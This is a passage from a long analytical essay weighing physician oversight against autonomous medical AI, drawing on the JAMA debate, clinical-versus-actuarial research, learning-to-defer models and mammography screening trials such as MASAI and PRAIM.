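Their argument also gives doctors no reason to override the machine on matters of fact. A surgeon could accept a model's estimate that a tumour has a 12% chance of being malignant and then discuss with the patient whether that justifies the larger operation. The argument therefore supports human control over treatment much more than over diagnosis. It has little bearing on reading a single mammogram, where the main value judgement was made beforehand, when somebody set the threshold.

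In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position on the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The court allowed judges to consult the score, but barred them from treating it as the deciding factor and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges would need such reasons even if the score were perfect, because a sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was. Like the medical associations, the justices were deciding on the powers of their own profession.

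### Trying a system whose failures are unknown

In an interview with Walker and Gorenstein (2026), *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, Wachter called the rapid rise of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine". Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is ‘happening now’* quotes Whyte on the practical problem: "Do you regulate before you try, or do you try and then you regulate?" As a compromise, a hospital can start using a system as an adviser before anyone knows all the ways it fails, because nothing happens to a patient until a physician accepts the advice.

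A trial of this kind can take a long time. If a system makes no severe errors in *n* independent cases, a hospital can be 95% confident that the system's true rate of severe errors is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error. A radiologist who reads 10,000 exams a year would take three years to read that many.

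Those cases are informative only if someone records what the machine advised and later finds out what was wrong with the patient. Ideally, the physician would also write down her own answer before seeing the machine's, because otherwise no one can tell whether she agreed with it or was persuaded by it. The trial's safety also depends on how well she catches errors. A hospital that doubts her ability can instead run the system without showing anyone its advice, and compare its output with what happened to the patients. This would reveal most of the system's errors at no risk to patients, although it could not show how doctors respond to the advice.

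Even when all this works, the argument supports advisory use only until the evidence is available. The AMA wants a more lasting arrangement, since it holds that physicians' responsibilities will not change however capable the technology becomes. Wachter is more flexible. He, Emanuel and Alon Bergman proposed in an article that autonomous clinical AI should need a licence, much as doctors do, according to another issue of Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

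A licence could, but need not, require a period of advisory use. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, under which a company could get a two-year provisional licence for AI that treats patients without human supervision of each case. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would receive the licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Under such a law, the trial could begin with no physician to catch the machine's errors before they affected the patient. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

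### The hotel doorman

The argument that Wachter expects to last is that physicians do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to hotel doormen, a comparison that the advertising executive Rory Sutherland made well known. A consultant who defines a doorman's job as opening the door will recommend replacing him with an automatic one to save money. But the doorman also hails taxis, recognises regular guests and keeps out unwelcome visitors, and the hotel notices the loss only after he has gone. Wachter thinks that people who would replace physicians define the job too narrowly in the same way, and that patients will still value the rest of it as AI improves.

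Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the doorman analogy wonderful but say it does not apply to AI in medicine. "Say what you want about doormen, but keeping them around doesn't cause deaths," they write. Physicians do make fatal mistakes, and if giving them the final say makes care less accurate, some patients will die as a result. Emanuel and Baker-Butler liken keeping physicians in charge to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

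The reply shows that the physician's other contributions must outweigh the harm her errors cause, but not how large that harm is. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions had prescriptions for drugs considered inappropriate at their age. Both figures predate today's AI systems, so they describe physicians working without them, not the AI-aided physicians Wachter defends. They also don't show how many of these errors an AI would have avoided. Some of the prescriptions may have been the deliberate deviations from guidelines that Parsons and Rodman call good medicine. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution, because better diagnosis or adherence to guidelines does not always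 mean that patients live longer.

Wachter's doorman analogy is a reason to keep physicians, but not to let them overrule a more accurate machine. A hotel that installs an automatic door can still keep the doorman to greet guests and call taxis. Likewise, a clinic could let a machine make the diagnosis and keep a physician to explain it, examine the patient and help her choose among treatments. To justify letting physicians overrule the machine, Wachter would have to show that the parts of the job cannot be separated, for instance because patients will not confide in a doctor who has no power over the diagnosis. He cannot rely on empathy alone, because he says in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) that AI can now demonstrate it too.

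## The view that the machine should decide alone where it is better

The *JAMA* article that Wachter disputes is by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, and two people who fund and build medical AI, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. The four expect AI alone to give better care than a physician who uses AI, but only in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis. They leave surgery and childbirth to people. If they are right, requiring a physician to approve each of the AI's decisions will harm patients.

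### From five tasks to a forecast

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* starts from the claim that AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five tasks. The table gives one comparison that the paper cites for each task, with figures from Medical Economics, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

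| Task | Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out relevant information | Favourable ratings for taking a medical history from actors | 85% | 50% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | Complex cases with the right disease ranked first | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | Average cost per case, 56 difficult cases | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Prescribing what guidelines recommend | Simulated visits with appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
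| Managing chronic disease | Median time to the right insulin dose | 15 days | Over 56 days |

Some of these comparisons are skewed in the machine's favour. The AI diagnosed 377 complex cases, but the 20 physicians worked on only 302 of them. In the study of test costs, the AI also found the right diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians, who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet to consult. Letting physicians use references in Microsoft's later study closed only a small part of the gap. Only the insulin figures come from the care of real patients. Topol objected on X that the case for AI therefore "remains unproven", as Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

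Ranji warns that better adherence to guidelines may not help patients. He cites as an example a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial does not show what the AI would have achieved alone.

The second premise is that the gap will widen, because AI keeps improving while physicians who rely on it may lose some of their skill. The four point out that most of the studies predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them tested older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, since an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer models. They can still count the old studies that AI won, because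 if an old model beat physicians in a fair test, a newer one probably would too.

Unlike Wachter, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely mainly on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments and on a review of 52 clinical studies. One cause they name is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

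They also compare medicine with chess. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat a computer in 2005, and by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of human and program. But a chess program receives the whole board as input, so its human partner has no extra information about the position, while a physician may know things about a patient that a program doesn't have.

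Emanuel put the argument more simply to Southwick. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors", and the better the AI becomes, the more likely their corrections are to be mistakes. A little algebra shows when this happens. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

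(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

Suppose she is an excellent reviewer, who corrects 80% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of its right answers. In 10,000 cases, her review has these effects:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 90 | 710 fewer errors |
| 99% | 80 | 99 | 19 more errors |
| 99.9% | 8 | 100 | 92 more errors |

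The physician is equally good in every row, and she starts to do more harm than good only because the machine improves. To be useful beside a machine with 99.9% accuracy, she would have to override fewer than about one in 1,250 of its right answers. The calculation assumes that she keeps overriding at the same rate, though a sensible physician would override less as she learned how good the machine was.

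None of the systems in the table comes close to 99.9% accuracy. If a machine is right 77% of the time, a physician who corrected half of its errors could wrongly override almost 15% of its right answers before doing net harm. So if physicians make the results of today's systems worse, they must be bad at telling a system's errors from its right answers. Better training or a better procedure might help with that, but hardly any procedure would help if the machine were nearly perfect.

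Owens quotes the four as concluding that autonomous AI "will likely be ready" for real cognitive tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated the forecast in September in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). Systems that are ready may still not be in use. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has yet settled who will approve them, who will be liable for their mistakes or how insurers will pay for them.

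The article concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulations. It exempts radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, so even by its argument the radiologist with the green box should stay for now. It also acknowledges that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes and in cases with atypical features, and that language models remain unpredictable when testers deliberately try to trip them up.

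Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. In the companion essay *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, the elder Khosla discloses an investment in a start-up co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company could presumably save money if it no longer needed the doctors. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a poor defence, but the medical associations have an interest in the opposite conclusion, so readers have to judge the studies themselves.

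### Too many broken legs

The psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl had made much the same argument in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They relied on comparisons of the kind Meehl had reviewed in 1954, which by then numbered nearly 100. In one of their examples, clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain damage.

| Who decided | Correct |
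|---|---|
| Experienced clinicians alone | 58% |
| Inexperienced clinicians alone | 63% |
| Inexperienced clinicians who saw the formula's answer | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians who saw the formula's answer | 75% |
| The formula alone | 83% |

The formula's answer helped both groups, apparently to the extent that they followed it. Both would have done better by following it every time.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. In their standard example, which comes from Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will go out, but he has broken his leg. The broken leg is a good reason to ignore the formula because anyone can verify it, it almost certainly keeps him at home, and it is too rare for the formula to have taken it into account. Few of the reasons experts give are this good. The three psychologists found that clinicians who were free to depart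 from a formula saw too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones. They thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but said nobody had properly tested this.

Clinicians still defend overrides with stories of exceptions. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), the consultant Jolene Ackerson recalls working as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. More than once, a patient's scans and coma scale score showed no change, but "something didn't sit right". She acted on the feeling each time, and believes the outcome would otherwise have been different. She concludes that intuition is "a clinical signal".

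It may well be, but her account covers only the occasions when the feeling turned out to be right. To find out how good a signal it was, the hospital would have had to record every patient who gave her that feeling, including those who were fine. Suppose there were 30 such patients and three were getting worse. Her intuition would have been wrong nine times out of ten, but an extra scan for all 30 might still have been worth it to save three. A vague feeling can justify another test even when it is far too unreliable to justify overruling a treatment decision. These stories also compare her intuition with a coma scale and some scans, and a model trained on thousands of such patients might have picked up whatever she noticed.

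### Insulin doses that no doctor approved

The insulin trial in the table is one of the few in which a machine changed real patients' treatment without a clinician approving each change. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a daily dose of insulin. Finding the right dose takes many small changes, since too little insulin leaves blood sugar high and too much can make it dangerously low.

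Half of the patients received a smart speaker with a program written for the trial. In a daily conversation of about two minutes, they reported how much insulin they had taken and their morning blood sugar, and the program gave them instructions for the next dose. The other patients got the usual care from their clinicians and a log to fill in. After eight weeks, 81% of the patients with the program had reached their blood sugar target, compared with 25% of the others.

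The program had much less freedom than the phrase "autonomous AI" suggests. Only its voice interface used AI. The program calculated doses with fixed rules from professional guidelines, not rules learned from data. Before it started, each patient's clinician set the first dose, the target range for blood sugar and the instructions for changing the dose, and could also change the maximum dose. Clinicians could watch the data as it came in, and they stepped in once for four of the 16 patients. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the technology "to let the AI independently decide the dose titration" (the stepwise adjustment of a dose).

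The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI has better medical judgement than a physician. The program did better because it was available every day. Over the eight weeks, it changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, while patients in the usual-care group averaged 1.6 dose changes and 1.3 visits to a diabetes clinician. A clerk who phoned patients each morning and applied the same table of rules might have done as well. The usual-care patients' blood sugar also rose during the trial, which may have exaggerated the difference.

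A more sophisticated program would not necessarily have done better. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues in people with type 1 diabetes, in which an AI that adapted insulin doses to each person controlled blood sugar no better than a plain calculator. Participants accepted 79% of the AI's recommended mealtime doses and 94% of the calculator's, so distrust may have reduced the AI's advantage.

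The Stanford trial is more useful as a demonstration of how to let a machine act alone. The patients using the program had 11 episodes of mildly low blood sugar, and the others had 10. The program cut the dose by itself after these episodes. Nobody in either group had a severe episode, but only 16 patients used the program, so the true rate of severe episodes with it could still be as high as about one patient in six.

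### What can replace approval of each case

Having a clinician approve each case protects patients less than it seems to. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that many clinicians know too little about AI to judge its output, that they tend to trust it too much, and that rushed workplaces leave no time for careful checks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, *BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probably cancerous. Agreeing with the AI is easier for her even when she is sure of her own answer, because if she disagrees she has to document and justify her decision, and she exposes the patient to harm if the AI was right. But if she agrees, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy.

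Price fears that doctors trust AI too much, while Emanuel and his co-authors fear that they trust it too little. Both can be right, about different doctors or about the same doctor on different days. Too much trust lowers *c*, the share of the machine's errors that the doctor corrects, and too little raises *w*, the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Urging doctors to be more or less sceptical would therefore improve one of these rates and worsen the other.

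The Stanford program shows two of the available substitutes. One is a narrow scope, since the program adjusted only insulin, and only for patients whose clinicians had already prescribed it. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) mentions a similarly narrow pilot in Utah, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The other substitute is a preset limit. A maximum dose works well for insulin because the danger grows with the dose, so a cap rules out the worst overdoses whatever goes wrong inside the program. In diagnosis, a hospital can forbid a model to discharge anyone with chest pain, but it cannot set a number that stops the model from mistaking appendicitis for indigestion.

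For errors of that kind, a hospital can audit a random sample of decisions and withdraw the system when its results get worse. Suppose a system normally errs in 2% of cases, and physicians audit 5% of its decisions, grouping the audited decisions into batches of 400. The hospital suspends the system whenever a batch contains 13 or more errors. If the system were working normally, about 6% of batches would still trigger a suspension. If its error rate doubled to 4%, each batch would have a roughly 80% chance of triggering one.

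Auditing a random 5% sample takes far less of the physicians' time than approving every case, but it finds errors only after they have reached patients. While the physicians audit one batch, the system handles 8,000 cases, and at the doubled error rate about 160 more patients than usual get a wrong decision before anyone can notice. The sample also misses 19 out of 20 isolated disasters, so the hospital would need to follow up complaints and unexpected emergency admissions as well. Approving each case could in principle stop any of these errors before it reached the patient, but whether it would depends on how good the approving physician is.

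Suspending a faulty system works only if skilled doctors can take over, which could become harder if they lose skills through disuse. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need such doctors for power cuts and cyberattacks. According to STAT, the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its requirements in January 2026, allowing many diagnostic tools to reach clinics without its review. This makes audits after deployment more important, although Emanuel wants autonomous systems to need a licence before they are used.

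### Better on average, or better for this patient

The argument has a gap that even a complete set of safeguards would not close. Suppose a machine and a physician each decide 1,000 cases, of which 100 are atypical.

| Kind of case | Cases | Machine right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 855 | 765 |
| Atypical | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 845 |

The machine is clearly better overall, and a hospital that had to choose one of them for every patient should choose the machine. But if the hospital could recognise the atypical cases in advance and give them to the physician, it would get 935 cases right. The atypical cases are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because Emanuel and his co-authors list cases with atypical features among those where physicians have held their own.

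Their best evidence from real patients has the same gap. In the study of 461 visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited against Wachter, reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's treatment recommendations optimal and 67.1% of the physicians', according to Physicians Practice. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were online and mostly for simple respiratory or urinary complaints. Even then, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The result supports letting that system decide simple cases in which it is confident, but somebody else would still have to treat about a fifth of patients.

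The step from "review lowers performance" to "review will harm patients" is similarly weak, because the studies tested particular kinds of review, typically one in which a person saw the machine's answer and could change it for any reason. The radiologist in the first section made 40 right and 50 wrong overrides, which left the pair ten scans short of the machine's 900. The hospital could instead let her override only when she can name a specific fact that the machine did not have, such as an earlier operation that left a scar. If this rule stopped 30 of her wrong overrides and only 10 of her right ones, she would be left with 30 right and 20 wrong, and the pair would get 910. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wanted somebody to test roughly this sparing use of exceptions.

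Emanuel and his co-authors are more persuasive about laws and contracts that require a physician to sign every output. Physicians Practice notes that many vendors sell this arrangement as the safe one, and advises clinics to ask how it will change as the models improve. A hospital that is free to choose can compare the machine alone with the machine under its best review procedure, and keep the review if it helps. A fixed requirement would keep the physician reviewing even after such a comparison showed that she made the results worse.

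## The view that cases should be divided between machine and expert

In the invented example with 900 typical and 100 atypical patients, the best result came from giving the typical patients to the machine and the rest to the physician. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol want radiology departments to divide their work in a similar way. In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, they argued that AI systems and radiologists should stop doing the same task side by side, because radiologists make poor use of the machine's advice.

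### Separate roles

A radiologist who sees the AI's answer may accept a wrong suggestion (automation bias) or dismiss a correct one, which Rajpurkar and Topol call automation neglect. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in the RSNA announcement. The editorial instead proposes giving AI and radiologists "complementary yet separate responsibilities", in a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. After at least one experiment with radiologists, researchers also recommended delegating cases rather than having AI assist with them.

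The editorial describes three ways to divide the work between machine and radiologist. In the AI-first model, the machine does an early part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the machine drafts the report and recommends follow-up. The third model, case allocation, sorts scans by complexity and clarity to decide who reads them. A department can switch between models. For example, a trauma centre might use AI-first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor-first when it is teaching residents.

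Only case allocation takes the diagnosis away from the radiologist. In the AI-first and doctor-first models, she still interprets every scan, and dividing the work on each patient with the machine mainly saves time. Doctor-first also protects her judgement, because she forms a view before the machine contributes. AI-first protects it less, because she may mistake a scar for a tumour if the machine's summary omits an earlier lung operation. She would then have seen no odd advice that might make her suspicious.

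Rajpurkar and Topol rejected complete automation too, and asked hospitals to run pilots before adopting any of the three models. Rajpurkar also suggested that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use, since the Food and Drug Administration does not normally examine how a product fits into a hospital's daily work.

### A rule that assigns each case

Dividing cases between machine and expert requires a rule that chooses who decides each case before anyone knows the right answer. Computer scientists call training such a rule "learning to defer". Early work, dating back to at least 1970, gave every referral to the expert the same fixed penalty, so the machine answered whenever it was confident enough. This ignores how good the expert is. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use a version that also counts the expert's errors.

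For each case, the rule needs the probability that the machine would be wrong, *m*, and the probability that the expert would be wrong, *e*. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *c* the cost of the expert's time. The expected losses are:

machine decides: *L* × *m*

expert decides: *L* × *e* + *c*

Each case goes to the machine or the expert, whichever has the lower total penalty. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) calculates the expert's total in the same way as the machine's, by adding a fixed penalty to a weighted penalty for errors. If an error counts as 100 and the expert's time as 2, her total is 2 when she is right and 102 when she is wrong.

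| Case | Machine wrong | Expert wrong | Loss if the machine decides | Loss if the expert decides | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 4% | 8% | 4 | 8 + 2 = 10 | Machine |
| Blurred scan | 30% | 15% | 30 | 15 + 2 = 17 | Expert |

The expert gets a case only if *m* exceeds *e* by more than *c*/*L*, which is two percentage points here. The machine's uncertainty alone doesn't justify sending her the case. If the blur made the expert wrong 35% of the time, the machine would keep the scan, because the expected loss, including *c*, would be 30 with the machine and 37 with her. The stakes matter too. If *L* were only 10, the machine would keep the blurred scan even if the expert were wrong half as often as the machine, because the expected loss would be 3 with the machine and 3.5 with her.

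Nobody can look up *m* and *e* for a new patient, so the program has to learn them from past cases for which it has both the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses. During training, the model gets the usual penalty for giving the right diagnosis a low probability. On cases the expert got right, it also gets a penalty for giving "defer" a low probability. The model gradually learns to give "defer" a higher probability on the kinds of case the expert usually gets right. In use, the program sends a case to the expert if "defer" scores at least as high as every diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the combined penalty leads to the best possible rule, provided the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

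Training the diagnosis and the referral together also helps when the model is small or the data are scarce, because the model can give up accuracy on cases the expert handles well to gain accuracy on those where she is weak. A hospital that bought a finished diagnostic model and added a referral rule afterwards would not get this benefit.

The expert may know facts that the machine was never given, and the referral rule uses only the machine's input. Past cases can show which kinds of patient experts do better with, but not that this particular professor broke his leg this morning. In advisory use, somebody who knows about the leg still looks at the prediction and can object, but nobody does if the rule leaves the case with the machine. Dividing cases is therefore safest where experts rarely know anything important that is missing from the machine's input. Screening mammograms of women without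 symptoms come fairly close to meeting that condition.

### The Swedish trial

Dividing cases also suits breast screening because nearly all scans are normal and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. A programme can therefore reduce radiologists' reading without leaving any woman's scan to the machine alone.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which divided cases in this way. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of exams would get each score. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that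 scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score. For exams that scored 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then looked at any marks the program had placed on suspicious spots. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The AI determined how many radiologists would read each exam, but it did not clear or recall anyone. Because at least one radiologist read every exam, this is not full case allocation as defined here.

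Two later papers report the results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025) covers the cancers found at screening, the recalls and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result, either before the next round or within two years.

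| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether they would also miss more, with a limit set in advance of 20% more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). There were 12% fewer. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial rules out an increase above that limit but does not establish a reduction.

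Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Allowing for chance, most of the additional cancers were apparently growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. The next screening round might have caught some of them while they were still easy to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 23 were in situ (not spread into the surrounding tissue), though about half of these were high-grade. The other 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which screening is meant to find early.

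MASAI also tested two changes at once, because the AI both sorted exams and gave radiologists scores and marks. The sorting must account for most of the saved work, since giving 90% of exams one reader instead of two cuts readings by 45%. But sorting alone can hardly explain why one radiologist found more cancers than two. The cause was probably the scores and marks, which are a form of assistance. The trial's success therefore supports a mixture of division and assistance, and Rajpurkar and Topol cannot cite it as evidence for separate roles alone. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt this mixture, according to Lund University.

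### The exams that nobody would need to read

A German study called PRAIM bears more directly on whether the last radiologist can also be removed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company some of whose staff co-wrote the paper.

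The program tagged 57% of all exams as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the exam harmless. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider, and she could accept or reject the suggestion. The program gave no tag or alert for the rest. Two radiologists still read every exam, including those tagged normal, and in the AI group at least one of them used the program. If either found an exam suspicious, a conference of radiologists, not the AI, decided whether to recall the woman.

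After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the comparison group. The alerts led radiologists to 204 of the 1,679 cancers they found in the AI group.

These figures are less reliable than MASAI's, because the radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the program. Some used it to read the exams it had tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. Adjusting for this more than doubled the difference between the detection rates, which were originally 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods, but random assignment would have made the adjustment unnecessary.

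They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate 15% lower.

Leaving the tagged exams to the machine would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 such exams, or one in about 7,700. A radiologist spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these exams, so two radiologists would spend nearly 170 hours reading for each cancer found. They also recalled 1,905 women from this group, which makes about 94 false alarms per cancer. Under the deferral rule, radiologists should read these exams only if missing a cancer is over 7,700 times as bad as having two radiologists read one more scan, and counting the false alarms would raise that threshold. Some people would still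 want radiologists to read them, particularly in a country with plenty of radiologists. Where radiologists are scarce, they might find more cancers by spending the same 170 hours on the other exams.

The figure of 20 may be too low. Radiologists who read without the program found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the AI had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate found with it. The numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which exams to read without the program, but the "normal" tag may have made some readers less thorough. If so, a second look at these exams is more useful when the reader doesn't know how the AI classed them.

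A Spanish trial with about 31,000 women applied a rule that left some exams to the machine. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10 and classed those scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of them, as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. The researchers ran standard double reading on the same women in parallel, so nobody's result depended on the machine alone. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by more than 60% and raised cancer detection by over 15%, but raised recalls by around 14%. Some of the time saved would therefore go into examining healthy women. Germany could not adopt the rule without changing its programme, which requires two radiologists to read each exam.

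A screening programme that uses two readers can also replace one of them with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, a difference well within the margin of error. Dividing the work therefore detected only slightly more cancers than full automation.

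### Finding the machine's errors in advance

A division rule has to pick out the cases in which the machine is likely to be wrong and the expert right. This is fairly easy in mammography, because a single score separates a large group of very low-risk cases from the rest. On many other tasks, nothing obvious distinguishes the machine's errors from its right answers.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. With one set excluded because it was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer among the people who saw each question was correct 49.9% of the time.

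The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect rule would have sent exactly those questions to people and scored about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried several rules based on the stated confidence of the model and the people. The best scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points higher than the model alone. The gain was small because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, which means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as a coin toss would.

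The people in this study were not experts, and Xu and colleagues point out that specialists might do much better on the harder questions. That would raise the 8.9%, but it would not make the model's confidence more informative, so a hospital with excellent specialists could still fail to send them the right cases. The study was also too small to show that the 0.4-point gain was real.

In the invented hospital, the machine alone got 915 of 1,000 cases right and a perfect division got 935. Suppose a mediocre rule recognises only 60 of the 100 atypical patients.

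| Typical patients sent to the physician by mistake | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 927 |
| 10% | 918 |
| 20% | 909 |

If the rule misdirected 20% of the typical patients, the hospital would have done better to let the machine decide every case. Emanuel and his co-authors could fairly cite this table. A poor rule sends the physician many cases that the machine would have got right, which does the same damage as wrongly overriding the machine.

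A rule for dividing cases can also use clues other than the machine's confidence. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, the radiologist Nina Kottler gives the example of an AI tool that is wrong on 30% of scans when the patient moved in the scanner. A hospital that knows this can send every such scan to a radiologist, whatever confidence the tool reports. Xu and colleagues' study shows similar patterns. In one set of questions, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model was better at detecting technical threats. Rules based on the type of case might therefore work where rules based on confidence fail, provided that someone has first measured how well both people and the machine do on each type.

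Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, found some support for dividing cases between AI and radiologists, using 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI was right on 92.0% of the judgements, the radiologists on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist with AI help, raised the score to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. A rule based only on which disease was in question did as well as any that used more information.

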